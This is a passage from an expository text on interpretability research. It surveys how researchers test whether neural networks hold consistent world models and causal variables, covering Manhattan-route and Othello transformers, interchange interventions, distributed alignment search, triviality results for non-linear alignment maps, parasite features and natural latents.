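These theorems apply to agents known to be competent across many shifts or goals. Researchers usually study a trained network whose competence outside its training data is unknown, but they can still test which situations it treats as the same.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for journeys through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". The true state at any moment is the current intersection and the destination.

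An older test checked whether a network's next move was legal, but Vafa and colleagues show that this can be very misleading. In one of their examples, players take turns dropping discs into seven columns. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, even though it has no information about the board. They therefore proposed two further tests:

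- **Compression.** If two routes lead to the same state, the network should accept the same continuations after both. A score of 1 means that it always does.
- **Distinction.** If two routes lead to different states, some continuations should be valid after one but not the other. Precision is the share of the differences drawn by the network that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that it draws.

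| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersection readable from internal activity | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | About 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | About 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | About 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The networks trained on shortest routes did very well on the older tests but badly on the new ones. They often treated a single state as several, depending on the route taken, and failed to distinguish states that were different. The network trained on random walks distinguished different states almost perfectly, but still split about half the states by route. None of the networks had a consistent variable for "where I am now", although a simple function could usually recover the current intersection from their internal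 activity.

Vafa and colleagues showed that this affects behaviour by adding detours, replacing some of each network's turns with random legal ones. The network trained on shortest routes gave a valid route 99% of the time without detours, 69% when they replaced 1% of its turns, and 8% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random walks still gave a valid route 74% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns. More varied training produced both a better map and greater robustness, as the theorems would lead one to expect.

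Occasional errors do not seem to explain the poor maps. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's directions, and it contained impossible streets and flyovers. When they instead used correct directions with random errors added at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

They also tested language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, meaning it often treated equivalent sets of clues differently. This is evidence that a system can solve such puzzles without consistent states, but GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the score doesn't measure what current models can do.

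### Testing how a network generalises

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues introduced a test that observes how a network learns new tasks. They call it an inductive-bias probe, since an inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise from limited data in one way and not another. It works as follows:

1. Propose a set of states that the network might be using.
2. Generate many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. In a board game, for example, assign each board a random 0 or 1.
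3. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' predictions on new inputs. Inputs with the same state should get the same prediction, and inputs with different states should often get different ones.

For planetary orbits, the proposed state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 100 examples, in which each output was a linear function of the state. They trained a copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies with a learner given the true state as input. The copies often treated two orbits as alike when their states were far apart, and as unlike when their states nearly matched. This result is broader than the failed search for a force law in the same paper, because it doesn't depend on any one physical quantity. Simplifying the problem to two bodies of similar mass did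 not help, nor did giving the network part of each test orbit's answers in advance.

The failure may have more to do with the training setup than with transformers in general. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that a linear function recovered the true spatial layout poorly from representations learned this way. They identify spatial smoothness, spatial stability and a preference for recent positions as three biases that a transformer needs in order to learn Newton's variables.

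In Othello, a transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training therefore made the network no better at recognising identical boards and worse at telling different ones apart.

Every type of network tested showed a statistically significant tendency to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often made mistakes, but the boards it drew still had the right legal moves. Networks that scored better on the probe were also better at learning new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces.

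For finite sets of states, the probe has an advantage over Richens and Everitt's method because its score depends only on which inputs share a state, not on how the states are coded. Describing Othello pieces as black and white, or as "mine" and "the opponent's", gives the same score as long as both descriptions separate the same boards. The probe can provide evidence about a network's granularity, but it can't choose between two recodings of the same states. The version for orbits depends more on the coding, because a change of coordinates can change which functions are linear. The analyst must also choose which states to test. Vafa and colleagues discovered the grouping by legal moves because they had thought to test it, and they could not have inferred it from poor scores for the full board.

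## Finding the variables a neural network uses

Behaviour can suggest which situations a system treats as the same, but an observer who can change a network's internal state can test a particular variable directly. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Propose a high-level causal model of how the network might solve the task.
2. Choose a layer of the network where one of the model's variables might be. In a language model, also choose a position in the text.
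3. Find an alignment map, which says which part of the layer's activations (the numbers its units produce) stands for the variable.
4. Run interchange interventions, replacing that part of the activations for a base input with its state for a source input.
5. Compute the interchange-intervention accuracy.
6. Examine the failures, revise the model, the layer or the map, and try again.

The first step depends heavily on the observer's ingenuity. Sun and Toneva (2026) call it highly ad hoc in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, because it is often unclear what a plausible candidate would look like for complex tasks.

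### Why reading a variable is not enough

A simpler method is to train a separate small model, called a probe, to predict a variable (such as the contents of a square on a game board) from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the rest of the network may not use it. In the circuit M\* from earlier, for example, a probe could predict from D₁ whether the first pair of objects matches, even though D₁ has no effect on the output.

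A probe's score can also reflect the data more than the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input already predict the variable, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom. In one experiment, transformers combined the results of several studies into a single estimate, and a probe decoded the total precision of the evidence. After a distribution shift, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the shift and 82% after it, so the network still extracted about the same share of the available information, even though the data had become less informative. This comparison makes probe scores easier to interpret, but as Garg says, it doesn't test whether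 the network uses the information.

### One interchange, step by step

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a network to do the same task as the XNOR circuit, which is to decide whether the relation within the first pair is the same as the relation within the second. They used the circuit as the high-level model.

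In the base input A A B C, pair one is the same and pair two is different, so the answer is no. In the source input D E F F, pair one is different and pair two is the same, so the answer is also no. The observer runs the network on the source and records the activations that the alignment map assigns to pair one's relation. The observer then runs the network on the base, replacing the same activations with the recorded ones. According to the high-level model, both pairs are now different, so the answer should change to yes. The network can't get this right by copying the answer to either input, because both answers are no.

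One success is still weak evidence, because a faulty map can produce it too. A second source, D E F G, in which both pairs are different, helps to tell the possibilities apart:

| What the replaced activations really carry | Answer with source D E F F | Answer with source D E F G |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | No | No |
| Pair one's relation | Yes | Yes |
| Pair two's relation | Yes | No |
| Both relations | No | Yes |

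Only a map that isolates the first pair's relation gives "yes" both times. Researchers therefore run many interchanges with varied bases and sources. If 88 out of 100 give the predicted answer, the interchange-intervention accuracy is 0.88. Guessing would give about 0.5 when "yes" and "no" are equally common.

### Distributed alignment search

Earlier methods searched for a map by testing one group of units after another, which assumes that each variable has its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show how this can fail in a network that computes "x₁ and x₂". Its two hidden units store the inputs in tilted coordinates, as in the earlier example. The network adds the two units' values, subtracts 1.8 and outputs yes if the result is positive. The units' values are −0.34 and 0.94 for the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1).

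Suppose the observer assumes that the first unit stands for x₁ and copies its value from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1). The result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs no, although both inputs should now count as 1. If the observer instead rotates the coordinates by 20° to undo the tilt, replaces the first coordinate with its value from the run on (1, 1) and rotates back, the units become 0.60 and 1.28. The result is about 0.08, so the network correctly outputs yes.

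Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation. It leaves the network and the high-level model fixed and repeats the following steps for many pairs of inputs:

1. Rotate the layer's activations for the base and the source.
2. Replace the base's first few rotated coordinates with the source's.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Compare its output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error.

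The observer still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) instead learns how many coordinates to swap, and applies this method to the language model Alpaca.

On the pairs task, Geiger, Wu and colleagues compared three high-level models that all solve the task. These are the best accuracies in the network's first hidden layer:

| Variables in the high-level model | Distributed alignment search | Brute-force search over groups of units |
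|---|---|---|
| Both pairs' relations | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Pair one's relation only | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Using the older method, an observer would have rejected a model that fits perfectly. The accuracy for both relations was at most 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third, presumably because the network had by then begun to combine the relations into an answer. A failure in one layer is therefore weak evidence about the others.

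Activations can also get a perfect score for one variable while storing a finer one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied a version of the language model BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. For example, a man in a taxi is also a man in a car. They found activations that behaved like a variable for "the first word implies the second", with an accuracy of 1.00. They then learned a second rotation inside this part of the activations, which separated out the identities of the individual words with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The network was storing the two words side by side, and swapping both had the same effect as swapping the relation between them. In the pairs task, the same test on pair one's relation gave an accuracy of about 0.51, so that network had kept the relation and discarded the objects.

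### The Othello studies

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million random games written as lists of moves. The network never saw a board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memory doesn't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

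They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, and the best nonlinear probes only 1.7% of the time. To test whether the network used this information, they altered its activations step by step until the nonlinear probe detected a different disc on one square. They counted as errors both the legal moves on the altered board that the network failed to predict and the illegal moves it predicted. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 in 1,000 positions that could occur in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 in 1,000 positions that could not. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network did represent the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

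Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and changed only the labels. They classified each disc as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move:

| Probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear, black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black, white or empty | 98.7% |
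| Linear, mine, theirs or empty | 99.6% |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is theirs and white is to move. Colour is therefore an XOR of ownership and turn, just as grue was an XOR of digit and ink. A linear function of ownership and turn can't compute it. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised empty squares but guessed every disc's colour would score about 76%, close to what the linear colour probe achieved.

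The new labels also made the network easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc and left 0.02 errors. Under the old labels, black and white, the direction that makes a square black depends on whose turn it is. Some of the network's attention heads, which gather information from earlier moves, attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. These results are good evidence that the network's variables are closer to "mine" and "theirs" than to black and white.

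One could have guessed these variables from the task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. It confirmed the linear result, with probe accuracy rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in later ones, and found that a linear probe succeeded even on a network with a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to seven models, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that such models learn the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) adds that using a separate probe for each square misses some of the structure, because square and colour are distinct concepts.

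*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then works out the legal moves. This account seems incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the board representation still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. They suggest that the network runs more than one procedure at once. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, and editing this variable affected its predictions too, even though it isn't needed to describe the current board.

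### Finding where an interpretation holds

An accuracy of 0.78 could mean that a high-level model is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, tell these cases apart by drawing a graph in which each input is a point. They connect two inputs if swapping the variable between them gives the predicted answer in both directions, then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Such a search will tend to find some inputs that fit the hypothesis, almost whatever the hypothesis is, so they also train a classifier to predict which group new inputs belong to.

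They tested the method on a small language model, GPT-2, that they had trained to output "true" if P and Q were both true or if R was true. They started with a high-level model whose only variable was the final answer. One location in the network appeared to hold this variable, with an accuracy of about 0.78. The graph split the inputs into those where P and Q were both true and those where they weren't, and swaps worked well within each group but badly between them.

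One would expect this if the location held only R. The answer is true when P and Q are both true, and otherwise it equals R. If P, Q and R are independent and each true half the time, swapping R alone would give the predicted answer in about 81% of random interchanges, close to the observed figure. Li, Tan and colleagues therefore added "P and Q" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which then separated P from Q. The result also showed that the network computes "(P and Q) or R" rather than "(P or R) and (Q or R)", which always gives the same answer.

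In larger models, the method showed that some interpretations hold only for certain inputs. Google's language model Gemma-2-2B answered questions about ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer". The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. This held for the first three statements and the last one, but not for the others. Using a classifier to select suitable inputs from the model's internal features raised the accuracy to 98%. In another test, activations in Llama-3.1-8B that were meant to represent a city's language had an accuracy of only 14.3%. Swapping them worked about 98% of the time among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones, but rarely elsewhere. The activations distinguished a few large groups of cities rather than encoding language in general.

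The method still needs a starting hypothesis, and most of the tests involved one variable at a time. Large groups may be harder to find when several variables interact.

### Specifying answers instead of an algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally requires a complete algorithm for the task, although it uses only the answers that the algorithm gives after each swap. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) require the observer to provide only what they call a semantic program, which is a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer a swap should produce.

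For example, a base question asks what colour coconuts are and labels four options X, C, P and A, with brown second. In the source question, the correct option is fourth. If the chosen activations carry the position of the correct option, replacing them with those from the source question should change the answer from C to A. The method reads the source answer from the network's probabilities, so the observer doesn't have to say how the network finds the right option, or even know which option is right. The method then learns which activations to swap so that the base question gets the corresponding answer.

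With the same amount of data and training, the method performed about as well as distributed alignment search on a standard benchmark. Its main advantage appears when the network is wrong. Muratore and Mathis tested Gemma-2-2B on school science questions, and it answered about 80% correctly. In swaps where it had answered the source question wrongly, its answer to the base question took the same wrong position in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% when they trained the method on the correct answers.

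The network seems to rely partly on something other than this variable when the options are labeled with digits. When the variable's value was swapped from a question with digit labels into one with the original labels, the network's answer followed the source's position more than 92% of the time. In the other direction, it did so less than half the time, even though the network answered 95% of the questions with digit labels correctly.

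Muratore and Mathis also trained a version that sets the variable directly, without a source question. It produced the requested answer 94.8% of the time on multiple-choice questions, but only 63.7% when the variable was the carry in addition. The method saves less work for the carry because listing its possible answers already requires solving the sum. They also warn that different sets of activations may pass the same test, and that a swap can change the answer through a pathway unrelated to the intended variable.

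### Discovering variables without a hypothesis

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model from the activations alone. They assume that units affect one another only through a small number of hidden factors, and their method learns which units each factor depends on and which others it affects. They prove that the model of the factors is a uniform transformation of the model of the units, so the model of the factors passes the consistency test for every set of background probabilities.

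Many sets of factors could fit the same data, so the method adds an anchor assumption. Each factor must have at least one unit that feeds into it and no other factor, and at least one unit that it alone affects. Given the true graph of influences between units, this determines which units connect to which factor. Each factor can still be recoded by itself, for example by reversing its scale, but mixing two factors would generally break the assumption. The assumption is weaker than requiring a separate cluster of units for each factor, since most units can still take part in several factors.

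In simulations where at least one side of each factor's relations was linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to decide whether a number is divisible by 6, and looked for three factors among each network's 96 hidden units. On a measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 1, the factors scored 0.72 for relevant properties, such as divisibility by 2, and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 5 or 7. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The factors captured divisibility by 3 much less clearly, with a dependence score of 0.32. The method may have missed it, or the networks may use a different strategy that happens to work for numbers up to a million.

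The observer must choose how many factors the method looks for, and Saulus and colleagues don't yet know what happens if that number is wrong. They also haven't tested whether changing a factor changes a network's answers in the expected way. Until someone does, the match with divisibility by 2 is the same kind of evidence as a probe provides.

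## Ruling out mappings that would fit any network

How much a high interchange-intervention accuracy reveals about a network depends on which alignment maps the observer was willing to consider. Distributed alignment search considers only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty if the observer may recode each layer in any one-to-one way. Every algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

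1. **One can list the inputs.** There are no more of them than there are whole numbers. This holds for text, because every text is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, and for digital images.
2. **No layer loses information about the input.** Two different inputs never produce the same activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that this holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, ignoring rounding. They also compared the activations for 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two alike.
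3. **Every layer can lead to every answer.** For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give it.
4. **The network is large enough.** It has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one spare unit in every layer.
5. **The network solves the task.**

### How to build a map for any algorithm

The pairs task from earlier shows how the proof works. The base input is A A B C, the source input is D E F F, and the high-level model is the XNOR circuit. Each possible input is given its own number. Because no two inputs share the same activations, a map can recode the layer so that every new coordinate equals the current input's number, for example 7 for the base and 12 for the source.

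The map's author chooses one coordinate to stand for pair one's relation. This is legitimate because the input's number determines whether pair one matches. An interchange then copies this coordinate from the source to the base, so it becomes 12 while the others, including the spare one, remain 7. No input produces this mixture, so the author can choose which activations it turns back into. According to the circuit, both pairs now differ and the answer should be yes. The author therefore chooses activations from which the network outputs yes, which exist by the third assumption. Doing this for every mixture, layer by layer, gives 100% accuracy.

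Without an intervention, the map turns the coordinates back into the original activations, and the network answers as usual. After an intervention, the map already contains the circuit's answer and the network only outputs it, so the network need never compare the objects in pair one. The same construction would work for the circuit M\*, or for an algorithm that copies the first object and makes all its comparisons in the last step.

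### An older argument about rocks and computers

Philosophers of mind had a similar dispute long before. On an early account, a physical system implements a computation if one can map its states to the computation's states so that the transitions match. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy. Suppose a rock passes through three temperatures in a morning, and a computation passes through the states A, B and A. The account implies that the rock ran the computation, because one can map the first and third temperatures to A and the second to B.

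These arguments convinced many philosophers that implementation needed stricter conditions. David Chalmers required the system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and have the same causal relations to one another. The rock's temperature has no such parts. Causal abstraction similarly requires each variable to respond correctly to interventions, but the new theorem shows that almost any network can meet this requirement. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore consider the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the old ones. They also compare it to the good regulator theorem and to Richens and Everitt's theorem, which likewise put no restriction on the mapping between an agent's internal states and the structure attributed to the agent.

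### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A map can exist even if no one can find it, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried to learn such maps from data. They compared maps based on groups of units, rotations, and reversible neural networks, which are non-linear. They measured accuracy on inputs not used in training.

On the pairs task, rotations gave the same pattern as in the original study, with accuracy falling sharply in the network's third layer. With a reversible network as the map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The earlier conclusion that the two relations are present in the first layer but mostly gone by the third therefore depends on allowing only rotations. More worryingly, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

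The second task used Pythia, a family of language models. After reading that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, a model should predict "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. With a complex enough map, however, the algorithm fitted models of every size, and the fit was perfect when their weights were random. For the largest model, Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated the test at different points in training:

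| Alignment map | Interchange-intervention accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy, and is close to perfect only at the end |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect later in training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Nearly perfect, except for a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, even before training |

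The model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. An untrained model violates the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover these results. The map probably learned to solve the task and used the model to output the answers. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they had also learned part of the task.

The table also shows that simple maps succeeded only after the model had learned something. Sutter, Minder and colleagues are inclined to see this as evidence that the trained model encodes the variable linearly, but say they cannot justify this intuition formally. They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they will miss any variable that a network encodes in another way, but if they allow all maps, they will find any variable they look for.

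It is unclear how often the first mistake would matter. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that store a symbol as a direction and its position in a sequence as a magnitude. No linear map can separate the two, but they knew of no non-linear encoding of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues are less confident that linear maps are enough, and cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix.

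### Whether generalisation can limit the maps

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition of implementation, as they did with M\*, because a working map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. They think it is hard to demand more of a causal explanation if the only aim is to explain how one fixed network behaves on one fixed set of inputs. But people usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict the rest. They may also want to know what the system will do after further training, and the tasks that interest them are often open-ended.

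For example, a child who runs the XNOR circuit on shapes and faces should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, if she can tell them apart. Whatever part of her brain represents "this pair matches" must respond correctly to the arrows too. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this is unlikely if the map is unrelated to how the system works. They think a contrived map may show that a system implements an algorithm, but it doesn't explain the system's competence.

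Sutter, Minder and colleagues also point out that their theorem proves a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. On the pairs task, no map did much better than chance for the algorithm that copies the first object. A reversible network trained on 1.28 million examples couldn't exceed 55% accuracy even on those examples. When trained on only 1,000 examples, it exceeded 99% on them, presumably by memorising them.

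These replies suggest useful tests, but they don't give a principled limit on maps. The map in the proof covers every possible input, including untried names and objects. A map that generalises perfectly therefore exists for every algorithm, and the only obstacle is learning it. The difficulty depends on the map's capacity, the amount of data and the choice of test inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps. These networks did fail for the first-object algorithm, but they learned nearly perfect maps for the algorithms based on relations, and those maps also worked on new inputs of the same kind.

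Further training is a harder test to pass by accident. The theorem guarantees that some map will fit the retrained network if the network still meets the assumptions, but it gives no reason to expect the old map to keep working. If the old map still works, that is good evidence that it tracks something in the network. But an observer can only test one map at a time, after learning it. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

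### Parasite features

Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use, even though allowing only linear maps would rule out the construction in the proof, which needs highly non-linear ones. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The paper adds a neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model writes.

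Suppose another direction in the same layer controls the verb. The value along it is −0.5 for singular subjects, and any positive value produces "are". In (gender, number) coordinates, "the man" is at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is at (1, −0.5). An alignment map can use the direction halfway between the two axes. Replacing the component of "the man" along this direction with that of "the woman" adds 1 to both coordinates, which gives (0, 0.5). The change in the gender neuron has no effect, but the number coordinate is now positive, so the model writes "are". An observer could conclude that the subject's gender determines the verb.

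Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a "parasite feature", which joins a direction that separates the inputs to a direction that changes the output, although the two are causally unrelated when the network runs normally. They proved that an invertible linear map can always create such a feature if both directions exist and the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. They also proved a version for rotations under stricter conditions.

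They then found parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, this map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. This example is harmless because nobody would propose that a language model works this way.

Their other example is more troubling, because it involves a variable that researchers had reason to expect. To add 27 and 64, a model might compute a "carry" that is 1 when the last digits add up to 10 or more. If the carry is replaced with its value from 18 + 11, where it is 0, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of such sums, but earlier work with rotations had failed to find the carry. The slightly more flexible map appeared to find it. Two checks suggest that it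 had found a parasite:

- **Removing the directions.** Without the two dimensions that the map had found, the model still solved 98.8% of the sums, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions left the accuracy at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that addition doesn't depend on them, though not proof, since language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.
- **Mapping the effects.** Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved inputs to points throughout the two-dimensional space and recorded how the answers changed. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the two directions could be lined up, and each input already lay in the region that produced its own verb form.

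The same carry signal could also be made to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry should not do. The model may still compute a carry, perhaps in a non-linear form that this map can't detect. "Causally unrelated" also has no exact definition here. Sutter, Yao and colleagues offer two signs of it: the features have nothing to do with each other in the data, and moving along one direction doesn't affect how the other changes the output. Deciding whether a feature is a parasite can therefore require judgement about the task as well as measurements of the network.

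### Which recodings preserve a variable's meaning

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows how far an observer can recode a network's state without invalidating a sound high-level model. The result applies to representations in which each concept occupies a block of several coordinates. Some learning methods can recover each block as a whole but do not determine the coordinates within it, so two trained models may encode the same concept differently.

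Two kinds of change are provably always safe, alone or together. One may recode the coordinates within each block in any one-to-one way, or rearrange the coordinates as long as the record of which ones belong to which concept is updated to match. Any other recoding invalidates at least one high-level model that could be built on the blocks. The result applies to interventions that set whole blocks, because setting part of a block may have no definite meaning for the concept.

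Their example of an unsafe recoding has the same form as replacing digit and ink with grue and ink. As before, an intervention that set one variable to a constant no longer does so in the new coding. Working out the digit also requires both new variables, so digit and ink no longer have separate blocks. The recoded model still makes correct predictions if one recodes the interventions too, but its blocks no longer match the concepts.

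An unsafe recoding can leave a particular high-level model intact. Suppose four binary variables form two blocks of two, and each block's concept is whether its two variables differ. Flipping both variables in the first block whenever the third variable is 1 mixes the blocks, but it never changes whether the first two variables differ.

This theorem sets a clearer limit than a ban on non-linear maps. It permits non-linear recoding inside a block but excludes the map that fits any algorithm, since that map makes every coordinate depend on the whole layer. However, the theorem assumes that the blocks and the high-level model are already correct. Zaghw and colleagues rely on other results to recover the blocks, and those results require assumptions about how the data arose. In a small synthetic experiment, they transferred interventions between independently trained models, and the interventions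 had approximately the intended effects. The blocks in a large language model may be harder to recover.

### Controls for an alignment map

Even without contrived maps, more than one interpretation may fit a network. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues report, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. Some interpretations are compatible. On the pairs task, a model with both relations and a model with only the first were almost equally accurate, and the model with both just adds a variable. Others conflict, as M and M\* do about whether the comparison of the first pair affects the answer. Even if only one map fits, it could still be parasitic, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues note.

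No single test excludes all of these errors, but an observer can check for each of the main ones:

1. **Random networks.** Fit the same kind of map, with the same amount of data, to a copy of the network with random weights. If the accuracy is about as high as for the trained network, it says little about what the network learned.
2. **Held-out input types.** Test the map on new names, objects or sentence structures. New examples of the same type are not enough, since maps for untrained networks passed that test. If possible, test the map again after further training.
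3. **Map complexity.** Report the accuracy for a range of maps, from groups of units to rotations to non-linear maps of increasing size. Researchers who use probes have tried to control for how much a probe can memorise, or to measure how long a description it needs, but they never agreed on the right balance between simplicity and accuracy.
4. **Rival algorithms.** Fit other algorithms that solve the same task, and some that the network almost certainly doesn't use, such as choosing a verb by the subject's gender. If an absurd algorithm fits as well as the favoured one, the maps are too flexible.
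5. **Unrelated directions.** Remove the directions that the map uses and see whether the network gets worse at the task. Then check whether the direction that separates the inputs is also the one that changes the output.

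## Testing whether different learners arrive at the same variables

An alignment map that passes all these controls still describes only one network, and its variables might reflect quirks of that network's design or training. If learners that differ in design, data and goals end up with the same variables, the variables more likely come from the environment. Agreement of this kind would be some evidence that the variables are privileged, meaning that their claim to be the right ones for causal description doesn't rest only on an observer's convenience. (Philosophers disagree about what else such a claim requires.)

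Learners can also agree because they have something else in common. If Liu and colleagues had let all their transformers use many past positions of each planet, they might all have learned Kepler's variables, which are less causal than Newton's. A shared task can also produce agreement, as it probably did when the Othello networks of Vafa and colleagues grouped boards by their legal moves. Shared data could produce it too. If every book described cards by digit and grue, language models of any design would learn to use grue. Agreement is therefore better evidence when the learners have less in common.

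Several theorems give conditions under which learners must agree, whatever their design. They also show how much the learners have to share beforehand.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations but that nobody observes directly, such as Cheryl's potassium level. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out hers. The answer depends on two conditions:

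- **Mediation.** Given the latent, the observables are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either observable alone is enough to work out the latent.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's at least mediates, hers must be a function of his, because Bob's latent must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and Alice's consists of information that both observables contain.

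Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse: Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of whatever latent Bob uses only if hers is natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, he learns nothing more about it from X₂. He could also use X₂, and Alice's latent is a function of each only if it is redundant. If both agents' latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they are recodings of the same variable. Approximate versions of these results hold when the conditions are nearly met.

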